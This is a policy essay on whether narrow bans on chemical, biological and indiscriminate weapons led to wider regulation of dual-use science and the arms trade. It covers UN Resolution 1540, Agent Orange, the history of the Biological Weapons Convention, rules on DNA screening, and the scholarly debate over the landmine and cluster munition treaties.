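UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires all states, including those outside the convention, to control exports of materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They must also secure these materials, police their borders and outlaw the acquisition of such weapons by terrorists and other private groups. The resolution defines "related materials" to include equipment and technology covered by existing treaties and supplier arrangements, such as the Australia Group.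 It does not make the Australia Group's lists binding, and each government decides what controls are appropriate.

The chemical ban contributed more to the content of the resolution than to the decision to adopt it. The September 2001 attacks had made governments fear terrorists with such weapons, and in early 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. Those events would probably have produced a resolution even without a chemical convention. But a government that quickly needed a law on dangerous chemicals could adapt one written for the convention, with help from the OPCW. The OPCW says its staff still work with the resolution's experts on legislation, chemical security and customs controls. The resolution has no inspectors, and poorer states in particular have been slow to put all of it into law.

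Spillover is clearer in the United States. In 2007 its Department of Homeland Security listed about 300 chemicals that companies had to protect against theft, release or sabotage. Some entries came from the convention's schedules, although the convention does not require companies to put up fences or screen their staff. The convention's contribution was modest, since many of the other entries came from an existing accident-prevention programme. Congress let the legal authority for the rules lapse in July 2023.

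### Agent Orange and the garden shed

Export controls and security rules are still meant to stop weapons. The United States went further when it restricted the herbicide 2,4,5-T, because the restrictions protected its own residents from an ordinary product.

In the 1960s American forces sprayed Agent Orange over South Vietnam to strip the leaves from forests and destroy crops. It was a mixture of two commercial weedkillers, 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T, which farmers, foresters and gardeners in the United States also used. Making 2,4,5-T left small amounts of a highly toxic dioxin in the product. From the mid-1960s scientists including Arthur Galston, a plant biologist at Yale, campaigned against the spraying. They warned about its ecological effects, and many critics argued that it broke the Geneva Protocol, which the United States had signed but not ratified.

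The decisive evidence came from animal tests of a range of civilian pesticides, which a private laboratory, Bionetics, had run for the National Cancer Institute. The tests showed that 2,4,5-T caused birth defects in mice and rats. The findings received little attention until critics of the war learned of them in 1969 and publicised them. The Senate held hearings in April 1970. On 15 April the government suspended the use of liquid 2,4,5-T around homes and on lakes and ponds, and moved to cancel its use on food crops. The Pentagon suspended the use of Agent Orange the same day.

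The weapons controversy clearly helped bring about the government's action on 2,4,5-T. The same scientists and study connect the two decisions, and without Vietnam the Bionetics results might have remained unreleased for longer. But the growing environmental movement was already pressing for action on pesticides. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had made them a national issue in 1962, and the first Earth Day took place a week after the announcement. The war probably determined when the government acted, and environmental politics made eventual action likely. The influence also ran the other way, because a test meant to protect consumers gave the Pentagon a reason to stop spraying.

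In 1970 the United States had accepted no ban that covered herbicides, so this effect came from a controversy over a weapon's use. The restrictions were also partial, and ranchers, foresters and rice growers kept using 2,4,5-T. The Environmental Protection Agency, founded in December 1970, suspended its use in forests and pastures in 1979 after reports of miscarriages in Oregon, and ended the remaining uses in 1985. By then the arguments were about American women and forests. The other half of Agent Orange, 2,4-D, is still on sale.

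### Most chemical law has other origins

The major laws on chemicals in general followed accidents and pollution, which makes it hard to credit the weapons ban with them. In 1976 an explosion at a plant near Seveso in Italy released dioxin over nearby towns, and the European rules on industrial accidents that followed in 1982 are named after the place. The Bhopal disaster led Congress to pass a law in 1986 that makes companies tell local communities about hazardous chemicals. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987 because refrigerants were damaging the ozone layer. The EU's main chemicals law, which took effect in 2007, makes companies register substances and assess their risks to health and the environment, whether or not anyone could use them in a weapon.

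These laws overlap little with the convention. For example, methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal, is not on any of the convention's schedules. OPCW inspectors could visit a large plant that makes it, because it is an organic chemical, but they would check that the plant was not producing nerve agents. National safety authorities would deal with a corroded storage tank.

The OPCW, which already has chemists on staff, runs training in chemical safety and emergency response. This helps countries with weak regulators, but governments still write and enforce safety law.

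### Can the inspectorate deal with artificial intelligence?

Artificial intelligence is a good test of whether this capacity can be applied to a new technology, because it directly affects the convention and the OPCW has taken it seriously. A working group of 15 experts spent 2025 studying it. Their report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes software that proposes new molecules, plans how to make them and, in some laboratories, directs robots to make them. It cites an experiment in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues altered a commercial drug-discovery model so that it generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some related to known chemical weapons.

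Under the general purpose criterion, a nerve agent newly designed by software is already illegal as a weapon. The inspection system is more vulnerable because it relies on lists of chemicals and on tonnages. The experts warn that thousands of chemicals similar to known agents may be as lethal and fall outside current controls, and that software might find ways to make a known agent from ingredients that nobody has to declare. They propose that the OPCW use the same kind of software to look for these gaps before others do.

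Their recommendations mostly aim to improve the organisation's own work. Eight of the sixteen deal with verification, staff, training and internal tools. Others would have the OPCW keep a list of companies that sell chemical design software, warn them about the convention and identify signs of misuse for governments to watch for. The report states that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though the experts think it could contribute to technical standards.

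The OPCW also has limited capacity to process declarations. Nearly a third of the roughly 90 governments that submit them use non-standard formats, including handwriting, so staff have to type in the data. A single declaration can run to more than 2,000 pages. The experts want software to read these documents, with people checking the results, and they urge the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers. Recruiting them may be hard because net pay for its professional staff has been frozen since 2024, according to a separate note on pay by the OPCW (2026).

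The organisation has been better at bringing people together. It held a conference in Morocco in 2024 with 190 participants. IBM and Google DeepMind took part in an expert meeting earlier that year, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a group concerned with AI risks. Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026) reported that the organisation's annual workshop in Seoul on the peaceful use of chemistry focused on AI for the first time in 2026. In September nearly 50 people from 31 countries attended another workshop in China.

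The chemical associations had a strong reason to cooperate in the 1980s, because a coming treaty would bind their members and restrict trade with countries outside it. Companies that sell design software face no such prospect from the OPCW, and neither do most cloud laboratories, which run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. The working group cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations running such laboratories. A laboratory that handles grams of unlisted chemicals falls far below the convention's thresholds, however many customers it has. The group discusses checking customers' identities, blocking requests for prohibited chemicals and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. The OPCW can recommend these measures to companies, but only governments can make them compulsory.

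## Did the biological weapons ban build controls on life science research?

Biological laboratories have no equivalent of the chemical weapons inspectorate, even though governments banned biological weapons two decades before chemical ones. The difference dates from 1968, when Britain proposed banning biological weapons on their own. Critics predicted at the time that this narrow ban would delay the wider one, so the proposal allows a direct historical test of crowding out. The resulting treaty barely regulates civilian research, and most of the rules biologists now work under came from elsewhere.

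### The argument over splitting the talks

Governments had discussed chemical and biological weapons together since the Second World War without result. In August 1968 Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons first, an idea that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, credits with helping to end the deadlock. Britain presented a draft treaty in July 1969, and Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* records the minister responsible, Fred Mulley, telling Parliament that it was a significant step towards eliminating both kinds of weapon.

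The Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries wanted any new treaty to cover both chemical and biological weapons, as the 1925 Geneva Protocol did. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the Soviets also warned that a separate treaty on biological weapons might intensify the chemical arms race. In August 1970 twelve states, including India, Mexico and Sweden, formally asked to deal with the two together. *The Prevention of CBW* (1971), a study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, raised the concern that a treaty abolishing only biological weapons might seem to condone chemical ones, and that soldiers who saw gas shells in their own armoury might find it easier to accept using them.

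The American delegate, James Leonard, answered the critics that month in a speech recorded in the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Ninety-First Meeting* (1970). He argued that the two weapons had different military uses. Biological weapons were of little use for retaliation or deterrence because diseases take time to develop. Gas worked at once, armies had used it in battle, and the threat of retaliation discouraged others from using it. He argued that a state that gave up biological weapons would therefore have no reason to make more chemical ones. He added that the United States had stopped producing biological weapons the previous November and was not producing lethal chemical weapons either. He called biological weapons a "relatively simple disarmament problem" and chemical weapons a very complex one, and could not say how long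 a chemical treaty would take or what checks would be adequate.

On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union changed sides and proposed a biological treaty of its own. Guhin, in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, told Henry Kissinger the same day that the Soviets apparently expected the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol before long. (It did so in 1975.)

The remaining critics then tried to tie the new treaty to a chemical ban. Mexico suggested that states could simply renounce biological weapons while they negotiated a treaty on both. It later proposed a moratorium on making the most toxic chemical agents for weapons. Neither proposal was adopted, but eleven states pressed for a firmer promise on chemical weapons. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1971), Article IX of the final text commits members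 to continue negotiating in good faith towards an early agreement on chemical weapons. The preamble calls the biological ban a first possible step, and Article XII requires a later conference to review progress on the chemical talks.

### Did the biological ban delay the chemical one?

The chemical ban took another twenty-one years. Governments kept pursuing it after 1972, which suggests that the first treaty had not made them complacent. The Soviet Union and its allies proposed a chemical treaty within months. In 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev promised a joint initiative, and their governments held bilateral talks from 1977 until relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections only in 1987. The United States resumed production of chemical weapons that year, after a break of eighteen years.

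The obstacles to a chemical ban therefore existed before the split. Both superpowers thought chemical weapons useful and could not agree on inspections, and they would have had the same dispute over a joint treaty. SIPRI concluded from Leonard's speech that the United States was not ready to agree to chemical disarmament. The Soviet prediction of an arms race also looks weak, at least for the United States, which made no new lethal chemical weapons for most of the period.

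Critics can still reasonably argue that the split reduced their leverage. Britain and the United States wanted a biological treaty, and once they had it, they no longer needed to offer anything on chemical weapons in return. Article IX set no deadline and no penalty for delay. But the United States had already given up biological weapons without asking for anything in exchange, so withholding the treaty would probably not have changed its position much. The narrow ban may have made the chemical talks somewhat less urgent, but it is unlikely to have caused most of the delay.

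The split may have done more harm to the biological ban. A joint treaty finished in 1993 might have put biological weapons under the same inspectorate as chemical ones, but the world would have gone another two decades without a ban on producing biological weapons.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has fifteen articles and is barely half as long as a single article of the chemical convention, according to law professor Tuzmukhamedov's 2021 legal note for the UN. It has no system for verifying that members comply. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that member or complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

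Other treaties of the period did provide for checks, such as the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which relied on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. But Mulley told Parliament that no advance inspection could guarantee that nobody was making chemical or biological weapons illegally, according to Hansard (1969). The American decision to disarm without asking for verification also reduced the pressure to include checks. France refused to sign. Its delegate said in November 1971 that the treaty could be the first step towards "disarmament without control", according to CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology*. France did not join until 1984.

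The Soviet Union soon showed that the French had a point. It was one of the three governments that took formal charge of the convention, yet in the early 1970s it began greatly expanding its secret weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to make vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

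By then members had begun to look for a remedy. A group of experts identified 21 possible ways to check compliance, and in 1994 governments agreed to negotiate a binding protocol. The mandate called for measures that would cover all relevant facilities and be reliable but "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The draft protocol provided for declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, investigations and a permanent organisation like the one for chemical weapons.

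In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that the traditional approach to arms control "is not a workable structure for biological weapons." American officials argued that the protocol would fail to catch cheats while exposing defence research and commercial secrets. This argument has some merit, since a small laboratory can grow dangerous organisms and a legitimate vaccine plant uses much the same equipment as a weapons plant. Opposition from American drug companies also mattered. They objected to routine visits and, unlike the chemical companies, did not stand to lose exports if their country stayed out.

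The biological convention now has far fewer staff and much less money than the OPCW, which has roughly 500 staff and a budget of €82.9 million. The convention had no permanent staff until members created an Implementation Support Unit in 2006. The unit began with three people and gained a fourth post after 2022, and the convention's whole budget is roughly two million dollars a year. The unit organises meetings and collects the reports on laboratories, vaccine plants and defence research that members have promised since 1986 to exchange. Only about half of the members send a report in a typical year.

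### The working group of 2022 to 2026

In 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, which put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. The group's draft report would create two bodies, one to advise on science and technology and another to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology. It does not propose inspections. Members' discussions of verification have mainly been about what a further working group would do and whether anything it considers could be legally binding. The United States raised questions about the second issue in August 2026.

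By the end of that month's session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports on the talks. That agreement is still fragile, because the group works by consensus and states can go back on every agreed paragraph if the whole report fails. Russia and Iran had raised objections in earlier sessions. Export controls were perhaps the hardest subject, since importing countries want to challenge refusals and exporting countries want to keep the final say. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without agreement.

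The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with the report still unfinished. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that UN secretary-general António Guterres urged delegates to agree that week. Even if they agree, a conference in 2027 must approve their recommendations, and the convention will still have no inspectors.

### Where the rules on research came from

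SIPRI noted in 1971 that the British and Soviet drafts of the convention both appeared to ban or limit research on weapons, which it thought no disarmament treaty had done before. It saw no conflict with scientific freedom, because a deliberate search for new weapons depends on a government that orders and pays for it. But the final text does not mention research, as the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, points out. The dropped wording would have helped against a programme like the Soviet one, but it would have been less relevant to a university experiment that is peaceful in purpose but dangerous if something goes wrong.

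Scientists themselves produced the first major rules on genetic engineering experiments. In 1974 Paul Berg and other American biologists called for a pause in some kinds of genetic engineering because they worried about accidentally creating harmful organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume safely. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned their recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after the meeting, did not cause these rules. The organisers of the meeting deliberately left weapons off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory safety.

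**Dangerous pathogens.** American controls on who may hold the most dangerous organisms mostly followed attacks. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground, and investigators found that it had also tried to make biological weapons. That spring an Ohio man with links to white supremacists bought plague bacteria by mail order. Prosecutors could charge him only with fraud, because owning the bacteria was not a crime. Congress responded in 1996 with a law that led the government to list dangerous organisms and register laboratories that shipped or received them. In autumn 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. A 2002 law then extended registration to every laboratory that held a listed organism and required background checks on staff.

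The ban did shape the wording of American criminal law. A 1989 statute, passed to carry out the convention, made it a crime to possess biological agents for use as weapons. After the anthrax letters, Congress also made it a crime to possess an agent of a type or in a quantity that peaceful purposes could not justify, which is close to the wording of Article I of the convention. The attacks prompted Congress to act, but the convention had already given lawyers a test for telling a legitimate laboratory from a suspicious collection.

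**Altered influenza viruses.** In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered bird flu viruses so they could spread between mammals. An American advisory board, created after the anthrax letters, at first recommended that journals leave out important details, then reversed its position in 2012. Flu researchers voluntarily paused the work for a year. The US government introduced a policy for reviewing "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research whose results someone could readily misuse. Scientists' warnings and the fear of terrorism after 2001 contributed to the policy. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories that summer, the government also paused funding for some experiments on influenza and related viruses. It replaced the funding pause with a special review in 2017.

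The Dutch part of the dispute is the best example of weapons controls being applied to ordinary science. The government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal, saying that European rules on dual-use goods covered the information in it. The rules drew on the lists of the Australia Group, which had added pathogens to its chemical controls. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether the rules applied. No American or Dutch official had needed the convention's own procedures, but the Dutch government had briefly controlled whether a virologist could publish, using rules meant to stop the spread of weapons.

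Laboratories can buy synthetic DNA from companies, and scientists warned that someone could order part of a dangerous organism this way without having to obtain a sample. In 2006 a journalist at *The Guardian* showed that this was possible by ordering a short piece of smallpox DNA. Several companies agreed in 2009 to check both the DNA and the customer, and the US government issued voluntary guidance the following year. The main cause was concern among scientists and companies, which the anthrax letters had increased, but the weapons ban had an indirect role. Companies decided which orders needed a closer look by using the American list of dangerous pathogens and export control lists that followed those of the Australia Group.

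### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In 2024 the US government decided that researchers with federal grants should buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders. The decision came from an executive order on artificial intelligence, which reflected fears that AI could help people design or obtain biological weapons. The government also drew up a broader policy on risky pathogen research, due to take effect in May 2025.

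On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace both. The order also stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Such experiments could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. Officials had 90 days to revise the screening rules and 120 days to replace the research policy, and they missed both deadlines. The order was a response to a suspected accident. Trump and his advisers believe that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, which remains disputed.

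Screening of synthetic DNA orders may become compulsory. The European Commission proposed legal duties for sellers in December 2025, and in early 2026 the American senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require companies to screen orders. Supporters talk mainly about terrorism and AI, and improved software has made their concern more urgent. When the chair of the Geneva working group opened its August 2026 session, he cited recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

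In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that reckless experiments abroad had caused the pandemic, and promised an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of an AI verification system. If this led to inspections of civilian laboratories, a narrow ban would have grown into wider regulation, as supporters of such bans hope. But the main cause would have been the pandemic rather than the ban itself. Nearly a year after the speech, the American delegation in Geneva was still questioning legally binding language on verification.

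### The case that the ban mattered

The strongest evidence for the ban's influence is in national law. Article IV of the convention requires every member to prohibit biological weapons within its territory, and Security Council Resolution 1540 later placed a similar duty on all states. France passed a law against making or stockpiling the weapons in 1972, twelve years before it joined the convention. Laws like these give police and courts a reason to ask what a laboratory is for. By themselves, however, they only carry out the ban, and don't set safety rules for peaceful research or specify which results researchers should withhold.

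The ban has probably also strengthened the stigma against biological weapons. No government now openly claims to have them, and CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in keeping them from becoming widespread. But the stigma is older than the convention, and Leonard argues that the weapons have limited military value, which could also explain why they did not spread. The Soviet case suggests that shame can lead a government to hide a programme rather than end it. The stigma may have more effect on scientists, because a biologist who sees weapons work as a betrayal of medicine has some reason to accept review of an experiment that could help others make weapons. This effect is hard to separate from that of the older medical duty to do no harm.

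Codes of conduct are easier to trace to the convention. After the protocol failed, members held yearly meetings on less contentious subjects, and in 2005 they discussed codes for scientists. In the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, published in 2021, Chinese and American researchers and an international network of science academies asked scientists to consider how others might misuse their work. The guidelines are voluntary, and members of the convention have not yet agreed on how to mention them. In August 2026 China said it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge", Iran preferred "take note", and the United States proposed deleting the sentence about them.

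## Do narrow bans protect the weapons they leave out?

SIPRI worried that a ban on biological weapons alone might seem to condone chemical ones. Some scholars have since made a similar argument, that the landmine and cluster munition bans made other weapons look respectable. This effect would be a problem for campaigners, because the more convincingly they condemned one weapon, the better the others would look. A ban can also protect other weapons by making people complacent, as in the main historical example, the nuclear test ban of 1963.

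### The critics' argument

Neil Cooper, who studies the arms trade, set out the best-known version of the legitimation critique in 2011. He thought campaigners won the bans because their case suited what Western governments already believed about war. After the Cold War, these governments justified military interventions as humanitarian and promoted guided weapons as a way to spare civilians. A ban on weapons that kill soldiers and civilians indiscriminately was consistent with both positions. Supporters of the bans usually give campaigners more credit, saying they made governments put people's safety before military interests.

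Cooper also saw an old pattern of governments condemning a few "pariah" weapons while being permissive about the rest of the trade. *Race, Sovereignty and Free Trade* (Cooper, 2018) goes back to the Brussels Act of 1890, an anti-slavery treaty that restricted sales of modern firearms across much of Africa. The act had a humanitarian purpose, since slave raiders used guns, but it also kept rifles away from Africans who might resist European conquest, and it did not limit Europe's own armies.

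In Cooper's account of the 1990s and 2000s, governments came to see landmines, cluster munitions and small arms as exceptional dangers, and to see trade in major weapons and dual-use technology more as ordinary commerce. If the first change helped cause the second, narrow bans weakened the wider regulation that their supporters hoped for. The timing makes this doubtful for dual-use technology. In March 1994, when most Western governments had not yet endorsed a landmine ban, they dissolved COCOM, the committee that had coordinated their Cold War controls on technology exports to communist countries. The loss of a common enemy and the arms industry's need for new customers are enough to explain why governments relaxed these export controls.

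Beier (2011), in *Dangerous Terrain*, also argues that the landmine ban and the case for high-technology precision bombing both depend on the idea that legitimate force distinguishes fighters from civilians. *Disarming Politics*, an earlier conference paper by Beier, starts with the 1991 Gulf War, when American officers showed journalists videos of guided bombs hitting their targets. The public came to expect that a modern air force could spare civilians, although about 93 per cent of the munitions used against Iraq were unguided. Campaigners then condemned landmines as bad weapons because they cannot distinguish fighters from civilians, which only makes sense if there are good weapons that can. Beier adds that blaming the mine drew attention away from the people who laid it. When a cruise missile hits the wrong building, the official responsible can blame the missile in much the same way.

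There is some evidence that campaigners relied on this contrast. In an open letter in April 1996, retired officers including Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition's commander in the Gulf War, backed the landmine ban and argued that other weapons could do the job of mines better. The campaign welcomed their support. The ICRC's *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* (2025) makes a similar case, defending the ban partly on the grounds that precision-guided weapons can now restrict an enemy's movement and can be redirected as conditions change. This argument may persuade generals to give up mines, but it relies on recommending other weapons in their place.

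Beier thinks it probably goes too far to say that the campaign played a significant part in public acceptance of later wars. The campaign also refused to exempt "smart" mines that disarm themselves, so it did not accept every technical improvement as a solution. The videos appeared in 1991, a year before campaigners founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, so the ban may have benefited from the good reputation of guided weapons but cannot have created it.

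Stavrianakis (2018), in *Controlling weapons circulation in a postcolonial militarised world*, extends the criticism to the Arms Trade Treaty, whose negotiators needed the support of the large exporters. She argues that liberal democracies have used the treaty mainly to legitimise their own exports. A government can assess a sale against human rights and the laws of war, approve it, and then cite the assessment as proof that the sale was responsible. Her examples include British sales to Saudi Arabia for use in Yemen. She quotes a description of this kind of reform as "arms control from below within the logic of militarism from above". The treaty does not cover weapons that a state buys from its own industry, and in her view the wider human security agenda barely addresses sales between Western countries or total military spending.

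This criticism is stronger than the one about landmines, because governments cite their licensing rules when they defend controversial sales. But opponents of a sale can use the same rules. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered the government to stop exporting parts for F-35 fighter jets to Israel, relying partly on the Arms Trade Treaty. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the decision belonged to the government, but told it to reassess the licence. The organisations that brought the case would have had a weaker legal argument without the treaty.

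### What the cluster munition ban allows

The Convention on Cluster Munitions offers a more concrete test, because its definition exempts some advanced weapons. The treaty text, reproduced in Britain's *Definitions of cluster munition, explosive bomblet etc* (2010), covers conventional munitions designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It leaves out weapons that release only smoke or flares, those that produce electronic effects, and those made exclusively for air defence. The exemption that caused most argument, Article 2(2)(c), is for munitions that meet five conditions. The Government of Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) puts them into national law:

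- The munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself.
- Each has an electronic feature that makes it inactive if the self-destruct mechanism fails.

The limits on number and weight are meant to stop a weapon from scattering explosives over a wide area. The sensor should direct each submunition at a vehicle, and the electronic features should prevent any that miss from acting like landmines.

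| Weapon | Submunitions | Weight of each | Seeks a single target? | Status under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BONUS artillery shell (Sweden and France) | 2 | About 6.5 kg | Yes | Allowed |
| SMArt 155 artillery shell (Germany) | 2 | Over 4 kg | Yes | Allowed |
| CBU-97 aircraft bomb (United States) | 40 | Under 4 kg | Yes | Banned |
| MAT-120 mortar round (Spain) | 21 | Under 1 kg | No | Banned |
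| F.1 "Ogre" artillery shell (France) | 63 | 244 g | No | Banned |

The countries that wanted an exemption had weapons to protect. According to the journal Disarmament Diplomacy, a loose group of "like-minded" states formed during 2007, mostly military allies of the United States, including France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Germany made SMArt 155, and France made BONUS with Sweden.

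*Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008) covers a debate in Dublin on 26 May. Germany wanted to ban weapons that attack an area and allow those that attack a point. Denmark and Finland called the exemption necessary. Norway proposed the weight condition, which it said would prohibit most of the cluster munitions that caused unacceptable harm. France, Sweden and the ICRC supported it. The ICRC feared that manufacturers would find other ways to compensate for a limit on numbers alone. The weight condition therefore made the ban stricter, but it did not rule out BONUS.

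At least a dozen delegations, including Austria, Lebanon, Mexico and Zambia, would have preferred no exemption. Several of their objections resembled the academic critique. Venezuela complained that the draft favoured certain technologies, and Jamaica doubted that any cluster munition caused "acceptable" harm. Austria objected that the criteria were abstract, since nobody knew how future weapons that met them would perform. It wanted members to report on new weapons and their effects, but the final treaty doesn't require this. Spain, whose industry made the MAT-120, called the limit on numbers arbitrary. Australia replied to the general complaint by warning that too broad a ban might lead armies to develop other weapons that did more harm to civilians.

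The ICRC explained that it had supported a total ban on anti-personnel mines, but thought the problem with cluster munitions came from particular characteristics. Once delegates accepted this view, an exemption was possible, because a manufacturer could in principle design a weapon without those characteristics. Cooper's critique fits this part of the negotiation well, since the states with the necessary technology kept a weapon that poorer states could not easily make.

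However, the exemption is too narrow for the treaty to have been mainly a way of protecting advanced weapons. France announced in Dublin that it was withdrawing its M26 rockets, which made up more than 80 per cent of its stock of cluster munitions. Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009) reports that France later gave up the F.1 shell as well, even though its submunitions could destroy themselves. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Cluster Munitions* notes that the treaty also bans the American CBU-97, although each of its warheads is designed to find and attack a vehicle. The Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* complains that the treaty would ban every cluster munition in the American arsenal, including some of the most advanced. The structure of the definition also put pressure on the manufacturing states, because the draft banned cluster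 munitions in general and a government that wanted to keep one had to argue for an exception.

The shells that the treaty left out have been in demand. The US Army ordered BONUS shells in 2018 while looking for replacements for its older cluster munitions, and European governments have supplied both BONUS and SMArt 155 to Ukraine. Treaty members can make and export these shells openly, which they could not do if the shells were banned. But Ukraine also needed to destroy large numbers of Russian armoured vehicles, so the shells would have been useful to it with or without the treaty.

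### Petrova's reply

Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, answers the critics. She agrees that campaigners did not fundamentally challenge the laws of war, but says they used "immanent critique", holding an institution to its own standards. Armies said their cluster munitions were reliable and that they took care to protect civilians, and campaigners compared these claims with what clearance teams found in the fields. Officers and diplomats, who had previously settled such questions among themselves, now had to defend their choice of weapons in public.

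Petrova also argues that the treaties restrained the United States, which joined neither, and made its policy look less legitimate. This contradicts the view that the bans served American power. One useful example is the CBU-97 bomb and its more accurate version, the CBU-105. American forces first used the weapon in Iraq in 2003, and Petrova cites a newspaper headline at the time that called it "civilian friendly". If campaigns against crude weapons make sophisticated ones respectable, this bomb should have been among those that benefited most, but its manufacturer, Textron, stopped making it in 2016.

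She and the critics disagree partly about what else campaigners could have done. Cooper wanted them to return to challenging global militarism. Stavrianakis describes a wider agenda that the United Nations Development Programme proposed in 1994, which included phasing out military assistance, ending subsidies for arms exports and taxing arms sales to pay for peacekeeping. Governments did not adopt it, and the landmine campaign soon attracted far more attention. But rich countries had already rejected similar ideas about disarmament and development in the 1970s and 1980s, before anyone was campaigning for a landmine ban. Beier concedes that the landmine campaign would probably have persuaded few states, if any, without its focus on the weapon itself.

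The benefits of the narrower approach are also large. Inkstick's *Withdrawing from Mine Ban Treaty Would Be a Self-Inflicted Strategic Defeat* credits the treaty with encouraging the destruction of more than 55 million stockpiled mines and the clearance of over 1,500 square miles of land. To argue that the treaty did more harm than good, a critic would have to show that legitimizing the weapons it left out did considerable harm.

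### Evidence that could settle the argument

Both sides can accept that the bans succeeded partly because they fitted existing ideas about war, but they disagree about what happened afterwards. If Cooper is right, the evidence should show that governments found it easier to sell and use the weapons that remained legal, and that they pointed to the bans when defending those weapons. If Petrova is right, it should show that states outside the treaties used the banned weapons less, and that public scrutiny spread to other weapons.

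According to SIPRI, the volume of international transfers of major weapons fell after the Cold War, reached a low in the early 2000s and then rose. It was 10 per cent higher in 2013–2017 than in the previous five years, then fell by about 5 per cent in 2018–2022. The landmine ban of 1997 came during a decline and the cluster munition ban of 2008 during a rise, so neither marks an obvious turning point. Wars and defence budgets affect these totals far more than treaties do. A better test would be to compare how ministers and officials justified similar sales before and after each ban.

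**Use by states outside the treaties.** American and British forces used nearly 13,000 cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003. Researchers recorded only one American attack with them in the following twenty years, in Yemen in December 2009. In July 2008, weeks after governments adopted the convention, the Pentagon said that from the end of 2018 its forces would no longer use cluster munitions that left more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. This evidence supports Petrova's argument, although American forces were mostly fighting insurgents by then and had less use for a weapon designed against massed troops and vehicles. The restraint also weakened when the Pentagon dropped its deadline in November 2017 and the United States later sent cluster munitions to Ukraine.

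**Spending on substitutes.** The Army responded to the 2008 policy by developing a new warhead for its guided rockets. The old warhead carried 404 submunitions. The new one bursts above the target and sprays it with about 180,000 tungsten fragments, which can't explode later. Petrova could point out that a state outside the treaty had changed its weapons to avoid a harm that campaigners had publicised. Cooper could reply that the Army had bought a more respectable way to attack the same area. Both would be right, but the new warhead is still safer for farmers who return to the field after an attack.

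The war in Yemen allows a closer comparison because a Saudi-led coalition used both banned and permitted weapons there. Human Rights Watch documented attacks with CBU-105 cluster bombs from 2015 and found that some of the warheads had failed to explode. The United States suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia in May 2016. When Textron stopped making CBU-105s that August, it said the political climate had made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. In December, Britain's defence secretary, Michael Fallon, told Parliament that the coalition had dropped British-made cluster bombs sold in the 1980s and that Saudi Arabia would stop using them.

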